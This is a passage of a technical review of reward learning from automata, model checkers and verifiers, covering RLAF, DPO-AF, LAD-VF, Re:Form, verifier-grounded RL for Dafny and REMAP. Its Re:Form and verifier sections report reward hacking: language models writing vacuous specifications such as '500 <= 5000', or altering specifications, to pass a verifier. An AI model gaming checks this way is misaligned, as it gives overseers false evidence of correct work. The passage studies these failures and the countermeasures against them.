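The score can go wrong in an untested extension for robots with incomplete information. If the robot does not know where the package is, the program tracks the robot's degree of belief about the location and adds up every increase in that belief, but ignores the decreases. A robot whose belief rises from 0.4 to 0.6 ten times, falling back to 0.4 in between, would collect 2.0 points, twice as many as a robot whose belief rises straight from 0 to 1.

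It is also unclear why the program needs comparisons. People give comparisons because they find it hard to put numbers on behaviour, but here the program computes a number for each run and then discards it. It could instead reward each move with the resulting change in score. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the robot would get 0.1 for each cell closer to the dock. If the package lay 8 cells from the dock, the move that picked it up would raise the score from −0.1 to 9.2 and earn 9.3. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so their total ranks all runs from the same start in the same order as the score does.

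Two hundred runs yield 19,900 pairs, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for a robotics task. However, all 19,900 preferences follow from 200 scores. Fitting a reward model to these preferences may have advantages, such as less sensitivity to the exact weights, but an experiment would have to compare it with using the score directly.

### Six environments and four baselines

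RLAF's developers tested the method on six tasks:

| Environment | Task |
|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest (5 × 5 grid) | Gather wood, stone and iron in order, making the tools needed for each, then craft a sword |
| Dungeon Quest (7 × 7 grid) | Use a key to get a sword from a chest, collect a shield, then defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman (6 × 6 grid) | Alternate between collecting wood and visiting a factory to make three tools, then go home |
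| Building Bridge (8 × 8 grid) | Collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory |
| Mountain Car Collection (20 positions) | Collect three items in order on hilly ground with limited energy, then return to base |
| Warehouse Robotics (6 × 8 floor) | Fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item and deliver it |

They compared the static and dynamic variants with four agents that learned from numerical rewards:

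| Baseline | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | +3 for a subgoal in order, −1 for one out of order, +9 for reaching the goal with all subgoals done and −3 without, −0.1 per step |
| Automaton shaping | +1 for completing a subgoal, −0.1 for any other step |
| Reward machine | +5 for a subgoal in order, −1 for one out of order, +10 for finishing, −0.1 per step |
| "LPOPL" | +10 for satisfying the formula, −0.1 per step, plus potential-based shaping |

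The values for the reward machine come from an appendix. The main text instead gives +1 for progress and −0.1 per step, which would make this baseline almost identical to automaton shaping. With either set of values, the agent uses plain Q-learning without the counterfactual experiences (CRM) that make reward machines efficient.

The last baseline differs from the published algorithm of the same name, LPOPL ("LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning"), which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018). In the published version, the agent gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes satisfied and 0 otherwise, with no shaping. After each step, the program removes the parts of the formula already satisfied, so F(p ∧ F d) becomes F d once the robot has the package. The agent learns separate Q-values for the full formula and for each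 remainder, and it updates all of them after every move, much as CRM does. On ten crafting tasks in Minecraft-like grids, LPOPL found the optimal policies, while a hierarchical method converged to worse ones.

RLAF expands the name as "Logic-Guided Policy Optimization" and credits it to Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening in one place and to Li, Vasile and Belta in another. RLAF's version is an ordinary Q-learner with shaping. Its description says that automaton states closer to acceptance have a higher potential, but the formula does the reverse, setting the potential equal to the number of transitions that remain. For the delivery robot, "nothing done" would have potential 2, "package held" 1 and "delivered" 0. At γ = 0.9, picking up the package would then add 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 to the reward, while making no progress would add only −0.2. Such shaping need not change the best policy, but it discourages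 the robot from taking the first step towards it. If the code follows the formula, this baseline was at a disadvantage.

None of the four baselines receives the distance to the next subgoal, whereas RLAF's comparisons include it for every run. RLAF's agents therefore get feedback on the way to a subgoal, while the baselines' agents have to reach one by chance. This alone could explain why RLAF learns faster. A baseline with the distance in its reward would have separated the effect of the distance from the effect of the comparisons.

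The main metric reported for RLAF is reward per cumulative step, a measure of how efficiently an agent learns. In two of the four gridworlds, the dynamic variant was the most efficient after enough training. In the other two, both variants were competitive with the baselines and often better. In continuous versions of the same four tasks, both variants beat the hand-written reward and automaton shaping. They also beat all the baselines in Mountain Car Collection and Warehouse Robotics. The results section does not identify a common reward for scoring all the methods, which matters because their training rewards differ in size.

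Mountain Car Collection and Warehouse Robotics are meant to show that the method works beyond small grids. But their states already record which items the agent has collected or which steps it has completed, so the agent has little need for the automaton's memory. These two tasks therefore provide little evidence that RLAF helps with history-dependent rewards, though they suggest that its feedback speeds up learning.

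In another experiment, the developers took teachers from the original four grids and trained students on larger ones, up to 20 × 20 cells, with new obstacles or moved subgoals. Some students used the teacher's table only to rank runs. Others also mixed it into their Q-learning targets, as in automaton distillation. Students with a teacher consistently learned faster than those without. The mixing is slightly awkward because the teacher's values are on the scale of its own reward, while the scale of the learned reward depends on the margin m, but this mismatch has less effect as β falls.

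### Do higher scores mean more progress?

The RLAF paper also reports a direct check of the teacher-based scores in Dungeon Quest. Across 200 trajectories, the combined score had a correlation of 0.87 with the agent's reward and a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the number of subgoals is itself a term in the combined score. If that term has a large enough weight, a high correlation between the two is almost guaranteed.

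A second test is more informative because it used only the sum of the teacher's values. The developers took 200 partial trajectories and let a trained policy continue from the end of each one 50 times. The policy tended to succeed more often after trajectories with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.84. Its success rate was 0.94 after trajectories that scored above the median and 0.73 after the rest.

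So the sum tracks progress in this environment, and the preference for circling did not dominate in this sample. But an agent that has already found the key and the sword has less left to do, so a simple count of completed subgoals would also predict later success to some extent. The test does not show how much the teacher's values improve on the count's predictions.

### A theorem that assumes too much

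RLAF comes with a convergence theorem. It considers a finite product process and a true return R* that is higher by at least some fixed amount whenever the automaton prefers one run to another. It also assumes that the reward model can represent the right order of runs, that Q-learning tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that with high probability

|R̂(τ) − R*(τ)| ≤ ε_r

for most trajectories in the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The conclusion is that the learned policy's true expected return is within ε of the best possible.

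The inequality does not follow from minimising the ranking loss on enough pairs, although it is supposed to. Suppose the true return is 0 for a violation, 0.01 for ending with the package and 1 for delivery. A reward model that gives these outcomes 0, 1 and 2 has zero loss at m = 1, however many pairs the program adds. A robot trained on it would keep the package, for a learned return of 1, rather than take a route that delivers with probability 0.49 and otherwise ends in the water, for an expected learned return of 0.98. The route's expected true return is 49 times that of keeping the package. Halving the learned returns puts them on the same scale as the true ones, but the return for keeping the package is still wrong by 0.49. The theorem can exclude this case only by assuming that the learned returns are close to the true ones, which the comparisons do not ensure.

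An appendix bounds the number of comparisons the method needs. The bound limits how often the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, so it does not help in the example, where the model ranks every pair correctly.

A weaker theorem would avoid the problem and would be enough for simple gridworlds. If moves never fail and every run starts in the same place, each deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory. A reward model that ranks all trajectories correctly then also ranks the best policy first, regardless of the size of the reward differences between trajectories.

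The other gap is that the reward model may be accurate on the sampled trajectories but not on those the trained policy visits. In the static variant, a random policy generates the samples. With four possible moves, a particular ten-move trajectory has a probability of about one in a million, so a reward model can badly overestimate it and still be accurate on nearly all the sampled ones. But training searches for the highest predicted return, so the trained policy may repeat this trajectory in every episode. The proof applies the accuracy on sampled trajectories to those the trained policy visits and assigns any remaining error to a second term, ε_t, but none of the assumptions limits the size of ε_t.

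The dynamic variant should reduce this problem in practice because it keeps scoring runs from the current policy, but the theorem does not model that process.

Other researchers treat these steps more carefully. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, distinguish preferences, non-Markovian utilities and Markov rewards, and study how they are connected. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) analyses a learner that runs two of its own policies from the same starting state in each episode and receives one comparison of the resulting trajectories. The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so how often one trajectory is preferred to another indicates the size of the difference in reward. An automaton's answers don't indicate this, because it always ranks the same pair the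 same way.

A program could make the automaton's comparisons noisy too, with errors that become rarer as the difference in score grows. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons would then recover the sizes of the score differences. But those sizes depend on the designer's chosen weights of 10 and 0.1, so the exact weights would matter again and would need the manual tuning that RLAF was meant to avoid.

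### Automata as advice

RLAF needs a complete automaton before training starts, which can be large. If the robot has to collect ten packages in any order, the automaton needs 1,024 states just to record which ones it has. An automaton can also be inferred from data. *Bidirectional End-to-End Framework for Transfer from Abstract Models in Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Alinejad, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2025) infers one from recorded trajectories and uses the same data to build a simplified environment in which a teacher can practise. *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (Smith and Wang) reverses RLAF's approach by inferring an automaton from human comparisons.

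One can also use an automaton without trusting it completely. In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) let the user supply automata as advice about an unknown reward. Each automaton classifies single runs instead of comparing two. According to the advice, a sequence of labels can earn a positive reward only if the automaton accepts it.

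Suppose the warehouse rewards the robot for deliveries, but the robot does not know the rule. The user might advise that no reward is possible before the robot has visited the package, which an automaton with only two states can express. The algorithm, AdvisoRL, first guesses a reward machine and trains the robot on it. Whenever the actual rewards differ from the guess, it stores the run as a counterexample. It then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits all the counterexamples and the advice. It does this by writing a formula of propositional logic that can be satisfied only if a suitable machine with n states exists, and giving the formula to a solver. It starts with n = 1 and increases n until the solver finds a machine.

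Good advice rules out many candidate machines. In the experiments by Neider and colleagues, it reduced the number of training steps and cut the computing time for learning the reward function by up to two orders of magnitude. Bad advice does limited damage, because the program discards an advice automaton if the robot ever receives a positive reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects. Even then, AdvisoRL converges to an optimal policy if the episodes are long enough.

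This safeguard depends on the environment providing the true reward. RLAF has no such reward to check its automaton against. If an engineer accidentally swapped the labels for the package and the dock, every comparison would favour visiting the dock first, and the ranking loss could still fall to zero.

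## Using a model checker to rank the outputs of language models

An automaton can only rank runs that the agent has already made. If the agent follows a written plan, a model checker can check every run that the plan allows in a given model of the environment before the agent acts. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used model checking instead of human judgments to produce comparisons for training a language model.

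### From a written plan to a preferred response

They call their method direct preference optimisation via automated feedback (DPO-AF). For the delivery robot, it would work as follows:

1. An engineer builds a finite model of the warehouse, with labelled states and the possible transitions between them. The engineer also supplies a list of temporal-logic rules, such as G(person ahead → ¬forward).
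2. The language model writes several lists of steps for the same task. A second prompt asks it to rephrase each list using only the engineer's propositions and actions.
3. A program converts each list into a controller, a finite automaton with one state per step that reads propositions and outputs actions.
4. The program combines the controller with the warehouse model. The model checker NuSMV then tests whether every possible run satisfies each rule, and returns a counterexample if one doesn't.
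5. In each pair of responses, the one that satisfies more rules counts as preferred. DPO then trains the language model on these pairs.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on driving, using the language model Llama 2 7B, 15 traffic rules and about 3,000 pairs. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60 per cent to over 90 per cent, and also rose on tasks outside the training data.

One task was to turn right at a traffic light. Before training, the language model's plan was to check for a car from the left, then check for pedestrians on the right, then turn. NuSMV found a run in which a car arrives during the pedestrian check and the vehicle turns in front of it. After training, the plan was to check for both in a single step, and it satisfied all the rules. A person comparing the two plans could easily miss the difference.

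The researchers also ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and found that each of five rules held more often after training. But the training preferences came from these same rules, so the results show that the model learned to satisfy the rules, which is only part of driving well.

### What the count leaves out

Suppose four responses satisfy 15, 12, 12 and 9 rules. They form six pairs, five ordered and one tied. DPO cannot use the tied pair because it has no preferred response, even if one of its plans is far more dangerous than the other. The ordered pairs also lose information, as they did in RLAF, because a pair with scores of 15 and 12 counts the same as a pair with scores of 15 and 9.

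A bigger problem is that all rules count equally. Suppose one plan for the delivery robot breaks only the rule against driving into people, and another breaks the rules to beep when reversing and to dim the lights at the dock. The first plan satisfies 14 rules and the second 13, so DPO trains the language model towards the plan that makes the robot drive into people.

The published traffic rules have a version of this problem because some of them overlap. Turning right on red in front of a car coming from the left violates three of the 15 rules, so a plan with only this fault satisfies 12. Driving straight at a pedestrian on green violates only one rule if the vehicle stops later, so a plan with only that fault satisfies 14 and ranks higher.

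Most of the 15 rules forbid something, and none requires the vehicle to finish its task. A vehicle that never moves therefore satisfies at least 12 of them, or 80 per cent, which is well above the average before training. The risk that training rewards staying still is limited, because DPO-AF only ranks responses that the language model writes, and a model asked how to turn right will rarely suggest staying parked.

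The designer could fix the collision problem by comparing plans on the most important rules first and using the count only to break ties. This would not require numerical weights, since DPO needs only a ranking of the plans.

### What the model checker verifies

NuSMV verifies a model of the plan inside a model of the world, but it does not verify that the text was correctly converted into a controller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rephrasing step can introduce mistakes, and they expect training to make these rarer because mistakes tend to break rules. But a mistake can also help a bad plan. If rephrasing adds a check that the original text lacked, the text is scored as if it had included that check.

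The proof also depends on the model of the world. Yang and colleagues show that a verified controller satisfies its rules in the real system if the model includes every transition that system allows, and note that the guarantee does not hold otherwise. The method assumes that every action succeeds, so an engineer would have to add wheel slip to the warehouse model as extra transitions.

The left-turn example shows how much a plan's result can depend on which states the model includes. The plan before training waited for oncoming traffic to clear, even with a green arrow. The trained plan simply turns left when the arrow is green, and it passed all 15 rules. One of these forbids turning left while a car approaches from the left, so the plan can only have passed if the model contains no state with both a green arrow and such a car. That state could occur at a real junction, where a driver may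 run a red light.

Yang and colleagues also found that an object detector was about equally accurate on simulated and real images. This does not establish their conclusion that the guarantee carries over to real driving, because the controllers in the Carla runs received their propositions from the simulator, whereas a real vehicle would depend on the detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a verified controller can still hit that person.

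A later method from the same group gives up some of this rigour so that rules can be written in plain English. In *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether a plan complies with a rule and explains why. A small neural network, trained on cases where a model checker supplied the correct answer, then estimates how likely the judgement is to be right. These estimates can be used to rank plans for DPO. Across four driving and navigation domains, the judgements were over 90 per cent accurate, and training on the estimates raised the planner's compliance by up to 15 per cent. However, the estimates assume that new plans come from the same distribution as those used for calibration, and training the planner changes that distribution. The planner could therefore learn to exploit errors in the estimates, as it could with any learned reward model.

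### Revising the prompt instead of the weights

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, use model-checker feedback without changing the language model's weights. Their loss is the share of rules that a plan violates, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2. A language model turns this result into a written critique of the prompt, and another call to a language model rewrites the prompt accordingly. They repeated this ten times with GPT-4o, using 20 samples each time, and measured the share of rules that plans for a wheeled robot satisfied:

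| Method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Rules added to the prompt | 0.013 |
| Worked examples added to the prompt | 0.800 |
| LAD-VF | 0.860 |
| LAD-VF with worked examples | 0.950 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 0.978 |

The first score is suspiciously low, since the same baseline reached 0.45 on the same type of robot in another experiment. The number of rules the table covers is also unclear. The general description of the experiments gives 15, but a further test lists three as the default and reports the same score of 0.860 with three. With ten rules, LAD-VF scored 0.710.

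The revised prompts transferred better than the fine-tuned weights. On an indoor delivery robot, LAD-VF scored 0.88 and the fine-tuned model 0.63, although both had scored 0.90 on the original robot. On a robot arm, LAD-VF scored 0.85 and the fine-tuned model 0.75. These tests were easy in one respect, because the published specifications contain only two rules for the indoor robot and one for the arm. Another practical advantage of revising prompts is that an engineer can read what changed.

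### When the language model writes the specification

In all these methods, people supply the rules. If the language model also writes the rules, it can earn a high reward by writing ones that are trivially true.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Re:Form*, which uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which the outputs must satisfy. The researchers trained language models to add specifications to existing code. At first, they rewarded output that compiled and that the verifier could prove.

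The models learned to write specifications that were true but barely constrained the code. One program had the postcondition 500 <= 5000. For a method that finds a princess on an n × n grid, a model's postcondition required only that each coordinate of the answer be at least −1 and less than n. The verifier correctly accepted both, because the code satisfies them.

As a countermeasure, Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If the reference has precondition P_ref and postcondition Q_ref, the new precondition P and postcondition Q must pass two checks:

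P_ref ⇒ P

P_ref ⇒ (Q ⇒ Q_ref)

The first check tests whether the new specification allows every input that the reference allows. The second tests whether, for those inputs, every output that satisfies the new postcondition also satisfies the reference postcondition. Suppose a program plans routes for the delivery robot, and the reference postcondition is "the route reaches the dock and stays dry". The postcondition "the route reaches the dock" fails the second check, because a wet route can satisfy it but violates the reference. The postcondition 500 <= 5000 also fails, because it is true for every route, including those that violate the reference.

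The table shows the effect on the smallest and largest models, which have 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The first row for each gives the results after supervised training on examples, before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Supervised only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B | Verification reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | With added strength reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
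| 14B | Supervised only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B | With added strength reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The verification reward almost tripled the small model's verification rate but barely improved its specifications. The small model trained with this reward would have looked slightly better than the 14B model if judged by the verifier alone. The strength reward lowered the verification rate but produced many more useful specifications.

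This remedy needs a reference specification for every training program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references and the verifier checked them, but a reference can still be weak, and the reward does not require the model to improve on it. Weak specifications also remained the most common fault. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a 3B model after reinforcement learning and classified 60 as weak, 51 as unprovable and 4 as trivial. *SpecRL* (2026) instead uses tests to reward specifications for being complete.

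### Partial credit for a fixed specification

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids weak specifications by fixing the specification in advance. The language model writes the program and the annotations that the verifier needs to prove the program correct.

Nearly all early attempts fail, so a pass-or-fail reward would be too sparse. Ma and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues, train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that such a group naturally contrasts verified answers with failed ones. But if every answer fails and scores 0, the model has no contrast to learn from.

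Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the proof obligations, the separate statements that the verifier has to prove. They take a weighted average of the share proved in each category. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks, such as whether an array index is within bounds, have weight 0.5.

Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety checks. A program that fails one postcondition scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67, while a program that fails two safety checks scores (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.83. Counting all six equally would give them 5/6 and 4/6, ranking the first program higher. The weights, which someone has to choose, reverse that order, as the delivery robot's collision rule required.

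The reward also has to deter cheating. A complete proof with the original specification earns a 2-point bonus. A program that alters the specification gets no bonus and loses 1 point, so it scores at most 0, no better than the worst honest attempt. One that makes the verifier assume what it should prove loses 3 points and scores at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

With a graded reward, the share of held-out tasks with verified solutions on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0 per cent. Both results relied on a second model trained to write proofs. Without that model, the share reached 88.7 per cent with the graded reward.

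A verified model of a program can still differ from the program people use. In SWE-Proof, another benchmark, each task pairs a bug or feature request in a real Python project with a smaller program that models the required behaviour. After training, the agent's solutions for the smaller programs passed verification in every held-out task. When it also had to change the project itself, its changes passed the project's own tests in only 72.5 per cent of tasks, up from 59.6 per cent.

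Researchers also use detailed feedback from formal tools to train models on planning problems. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) compares feedback that only marks each action as valid or invalid with feedback that explains, for example, which precondition failed. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model translate task descriptions into PDDL, a standard planning language. It uses a planner's results for preference optimisation, and when planning fails at inference time, it converts the error log into instructions for local repairs.

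### Rules extracted from preferences

If nobody has written any rules, a program can try to extract them from existing comparisons. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, justify the preference in each of 256 comparisons between chatbot answers, then extract general rules from its reasoning and merge duplicates. One of the resulting rules is that an answer should balance thoroughness and brevity, which no model checker could test. A smaller language model therefore judges whether an answer satisfies each rule, and AutoRule adds the scaled share of rules satisfied to the score from an ordinary reward model.

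On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, the trained model won 21.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, and the best baseline won 16.8 per cent. The gain was much smaller on held-out prompts from the main training dataset, where the trained model won 77.2 per cent of comparisons and the best baseline won 76.1 per cent. The rule reward also seemed to reduce reward hacking. In a longer training run, the win rates of two of the three baselines fell after step 52, while AutoRule's stayed high, though each measurement used only 128 examples.

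The judge is much less reliable than a model checker. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, it gave its more common answer only about 83 per cent of the time on average. They switched off random sampling for training, which makes the answers repeatable but no more accurate. The gain also depended on the scaling and on an added requirement that answers be concise. Without them, the AlpacaEval figure fell to 14.5 per cent, below the best baseline.

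## Learning an automaton by asking which sequence is better

AutoRule's rules are English sentences, so only a language model can apply them. A program that infers an automaton from comparisons can run it on any sequence of labels without consulting a judge again. The classic way to learn an automaton requires someone to say whether each sequence is acceptable, which is harder than comparing two sequences. Newer algorithms replace most of those answers with comparisons.

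### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin published L* in 1987. The program knows which symbols can occur and asks a judge two kinds of question. In a membership query, it shows the judge one sequence and asks whether the unknown automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the judge returns a counterexample, a sequence the proposed automaton gets wrong.

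*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses a two-letter example that fits the last leg of the delivery task, when the robot already has the package. The letter b stands for a step into the dock and a for a step anywhere else. The robot earns 1 for the step that first takes it into the dock and 0 for every other step. The sequences b, ab and aab therefore have the output 1, while a, ba and bab have the output 0. The algorithm learns a Moore machine, an automaton with an output attached to each state. A program can then convert it into a reward machine.

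L* keeps the judge's answers in an observation table. Each row represents a sequence, each column represents a possible continuation, and each entry is the output after the sequence followed by the continuation. If two rows have the same entries, L* treats their sequences as leading to the same state.

At first the only column is "nothing added". The empty sequence represents the starting state, and the rows for a and b show where each letter leads from there. The judge gives the outputs 0, 0 and 1. Before the program can build a machine, the table must pass two tests:

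- It must be closed, which means that every letter leads from a known state to a known state. Here b leads to a row with a 1, and no known state has that row. The program makes b a new state and asks about ba and bb, which both have the output 0.
- It must be consistent, which means that if two states have the same row, adding the same letter to both gives the same row again. If it doesn't, the program adds a column that tells the two apart.

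The table now passes both tests and yields a machine with two states. It outputs 1 when the robot enters the dock, then returns to the starting state whatever the robot does next. It would therefore reward the robot again for leaving the dock and coming back.

### REMAP: a table of unknowns

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri's algorithm, REMAP, follows the same procedure without membership queries. It asks the judge which of two sequences has the higher output, or whether they tie. In the example, it works as follows:

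1. The outputs of the empty sequence, a and b are three unknowns. The judge says that the empty sequence and a tie and that b is better than both. The program merges the first two unknowns into one, x, calls the third y, and records that y > x.
2. The row for b contains y, which no known state has, so the program makes b a new state. According to the judge, ba and bb both tie with the empty sequence, so their entries are x.
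3. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy y > x. The only outputs available are 0 and 1, so x is 0 and y is 1. The program presents the same two-state machine that L* built.
4. The judge rejects it with the counterexample bab, for which the machine outputs 1, and adds that the correct output is 0.
5. The program makes b, ba and bab states and asks for the comparisons it is missing. The table is now inconsistent. The empty sequence and ba both have the entry x, but adding b gives y in the first case and x in the second. The program therefore adds a column for the continuation b.

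| Sequence so far | Nothing added | b added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | x | y |
| a | x | y |
| b | y | x |
| ba | x | x |
| bab | x | x |

The four remaining rows are the same as the row for ba. There are three different rows, so the next machine has three states, which we can call "carrying", "just delivered" and "finished". It is correct, and the algorithm stops.

If the program did not merge the unknowns, every entry would keep its own name, no two rows would match, and the program could not detect that two sequences lead to the same state.

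The final table contains 14 different sequences, so L* would need 14 labels to fill it. REMAP has to rank the same 14 sequences, which takes at least 13 comparisons and usually more. It sorts them with a standard algorithm, using the judge's answers in place of numerical comparisons, and merges each new batch into the sorted list.

### Guarantees and costs

If the judge answers consistently and can check a proposed machine exactly, REMAP provably finds the smallest correct machine. A counterexample arises either because the proposed machine has too few states, as with bab, or because the solver chose a wrong output value, which the judge's correction fixes. Each counterexample therefore leads to at least one new state or one newly known value. With n states and k possible outputs, REMAP needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries.

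The full delivery task needs four states: "nothing done", "package held", "delivered", and a final one for both violations and the time after delivery, since neither earns further reward. With two possible outputs, learning the automaton takes at most five equivalence queries.

Hsiung and colleagues also prove that the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. This formula treats the number of labels as a constant, but the table grows in proportion to the number of labels. If no counterexample is longer than five steps, their proof limits the table for the delivery task to 580 sequences with four possible labels. With ten propositions, there can be 1,024 labels, and the limit rises to 118,900 sequences.

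The experiments tested REMAP on 14 tasks from two gridworlds. In OfficeWorld, for example, an agent collects coffee and mail and takes them to a particular room. In CraftWorld, it gathers materials and makes tools in a certain order while avoiding hazards. A program with access to the true reward machine judged which sequence was better. The ten CraftWorld machines came from earlier work, and six needed repairs first because, when two propositions became true at the same time, two transitions applied and nothing determined which one to take. Writing an automaton by hand is evidently error-prone even for specialists.

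With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the correct machine every time. The number of comparisons closely followed 0.21 · N ln N, where N is the number of sequences in the table, or about 780 comparisons for 580 sequences. Christiano and colleagues' judges took three to five seconds per answer, so a person might need about an hour to make that many. For 118,900 sequences, the formula gives about 290,000 comparisons, which is far too many for a person to answer.

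An exact check requires the judge to have an automaton to compare with the proposed one, and somebody who had one would have no need to learn it. Hsiung and colleagues therefore also let the judge test the machine on random sequences. For the k-th equivalence query, the judge checks at least

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)

of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final machine is then wrong on at most a share ε of sequences drawn from the same distribution.

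They ran this version 100 times per task and counted a machine as correct if it matched the true one on every test sequence. The simpler tasks had about 36,000 test sequences, and the hardest had up to 24.6 million. As the judge checked more sequences per query, the share of correct machines approached 100 per cent on all 14 tasks. Policies trained on the learned machines also came to earn as much reward as policies trained on the true ones.

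### Where the judge gives more than comparisons

REMAP's judge also states the correct output for each counterexample, which a comparison cannot provide. This made no difference in the two-letter example, because only one assignment of 0 and 1 satisfies y > x. But suppose a machine distinguishes violation, package only and delivery, and its possible outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Four assignments fit the order of the three outcomes. Two of them give violation 0 and delivery 1 but differ on whether package only is worth 0.5 or 0.7. That difference determined which policy was better in the earlier example of a risky route and a guaranteed "package only". REMAP can choose between the two assignments only because the judge eventually states the correct value.

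Hsiung and colleagues describe weaker corrections, such as "the output is not 0.7", but prove their guarantees for the full correction. They also define a looser equivalence, under which a machine only has to rank all sequences correctly. This would be a more natural goal for a judge who can only compare sequences, though it would leave the value of "package only" undetermined.

With exact equivalence queries, the judge has to state only a few numbers, at most one per counterexample. With random testing, the judge has to state many more, because checking a machine on a random sequence requires the sequence's correct output, and giving that output is the same as answering a membership query. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, the five equivalence queries for the delivery task could require 74, 88, 102, 116 and 130 checks, or 510 in total. Comparisons could replace many of these stated outputs.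 Once the judge has stated the output of one sequence, the program can ask whether a new sequence with the same predicted output ties with it.

The random sequences may also be a poor test of the task. In the experiments, their average length was five, and every label was equally likely. For the four-label delivery task, only one such sequence in 36 ends with a first, dry delivery. A machine that always outputs 0 is therefore wrong only about 3 per cent of the time, well within the 5 per cent tolerance.

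REMAP may well start by proposing a machine that never rewards the robot, because no one-step sequence in its starting table earns a reward. There is then a 12 per cent chance that none of the 74 test sequences ends with a rewarded delivery, in which case the algorithm stops with that machine. With 500 test sequences, the chance is less than one in a million. An engineer could also draw some of the test sequences from successful runs, if any exist yet.

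Human judges would also make mistakes. If a person answers wrongly one time in a hundred, 780 comparisons will contain about eight errors on average, and the chance of no errors is about 1 in 2,500. REMAP cannot recover from some of these errors. In the two-letter example, if the judge mistakenly calls b and the empty sequence equal, the program permanently merges x and y. Later corrections can then require the merged unknown to be both 0 and 1, which leaves the solver with no solution. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

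### When the judge compares whole runs

REMAP also assumes that the judge compares sequences only by the reward for their last step. The judge therefore has to say that *a* and *bab* tie, even though most people would prefer *bab*, which contains a delivery while *a* does not.

If the judge consistently compared total rewards instead, REMAP would learn a machine that outputs the total so far. In this example, that machine outputs 1 from the first delivery onward, so if it were used as a reward machine, it would keep rewarding the robot at every step after the delivery. If the robot received a reward of 1 for every delivery, with no limit on the number of deliveries, the total would have no upper limit, and no machine with finitely many outputs could represent it.

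*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) presents a later algorithm, QUINTIC, that deals with this problem. QUINTIC learns quantitative automata, which combine the outputs along a sequence into a single value. The value can be a sum, a discounted sum, a product or, as in REMAP, just the last output. A discounted sum matches the return that a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises.

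Comparisons of totals are harder to interpret. Suppose the judge says that ab and b have the same total. Let r(w) be the output of the state that a sequence w leads to. Both totals include the output of the starting state, so the answer means that

r(a) + r(ab) = r(b)

If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2, one solution is r(a) = 0 and r(ab) = r(b) = 1. Another is r(a) = r(ab) = 1 and r(b) = 2. The sequences ab and b could lead to the same state only in the first solution. Merging unknowns as soon as two sequences tie, as REMAP does, would therefore be unsafe here.

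QUINTIC instead guesses which unknowns are equal, builds an automaton from that guess, and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. A solver for arithmetic constraints checks whether the guess fits all the answers so far. Hsiung and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the smallest correct automaton, and in their experiments QUINTIC learned automata of all four types.

QUINTIC also lets the judge give the weaker correction, saying only that a machine's value for a sequence is wrong. This makes the search larger, because the program tests every possible assignment of outputs to the current states before it tries a different structure. Four states and three possible outputs allow 81 assignments, although the comparisons rule some of them out. The program must also be given the formula the judge uses to combine rewards in advance. If a person's preferences don't follow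 a sum, a discounted sum or any other formula, it is unclear which formula the engineer should choose.

### Choosing between labels and comparisons

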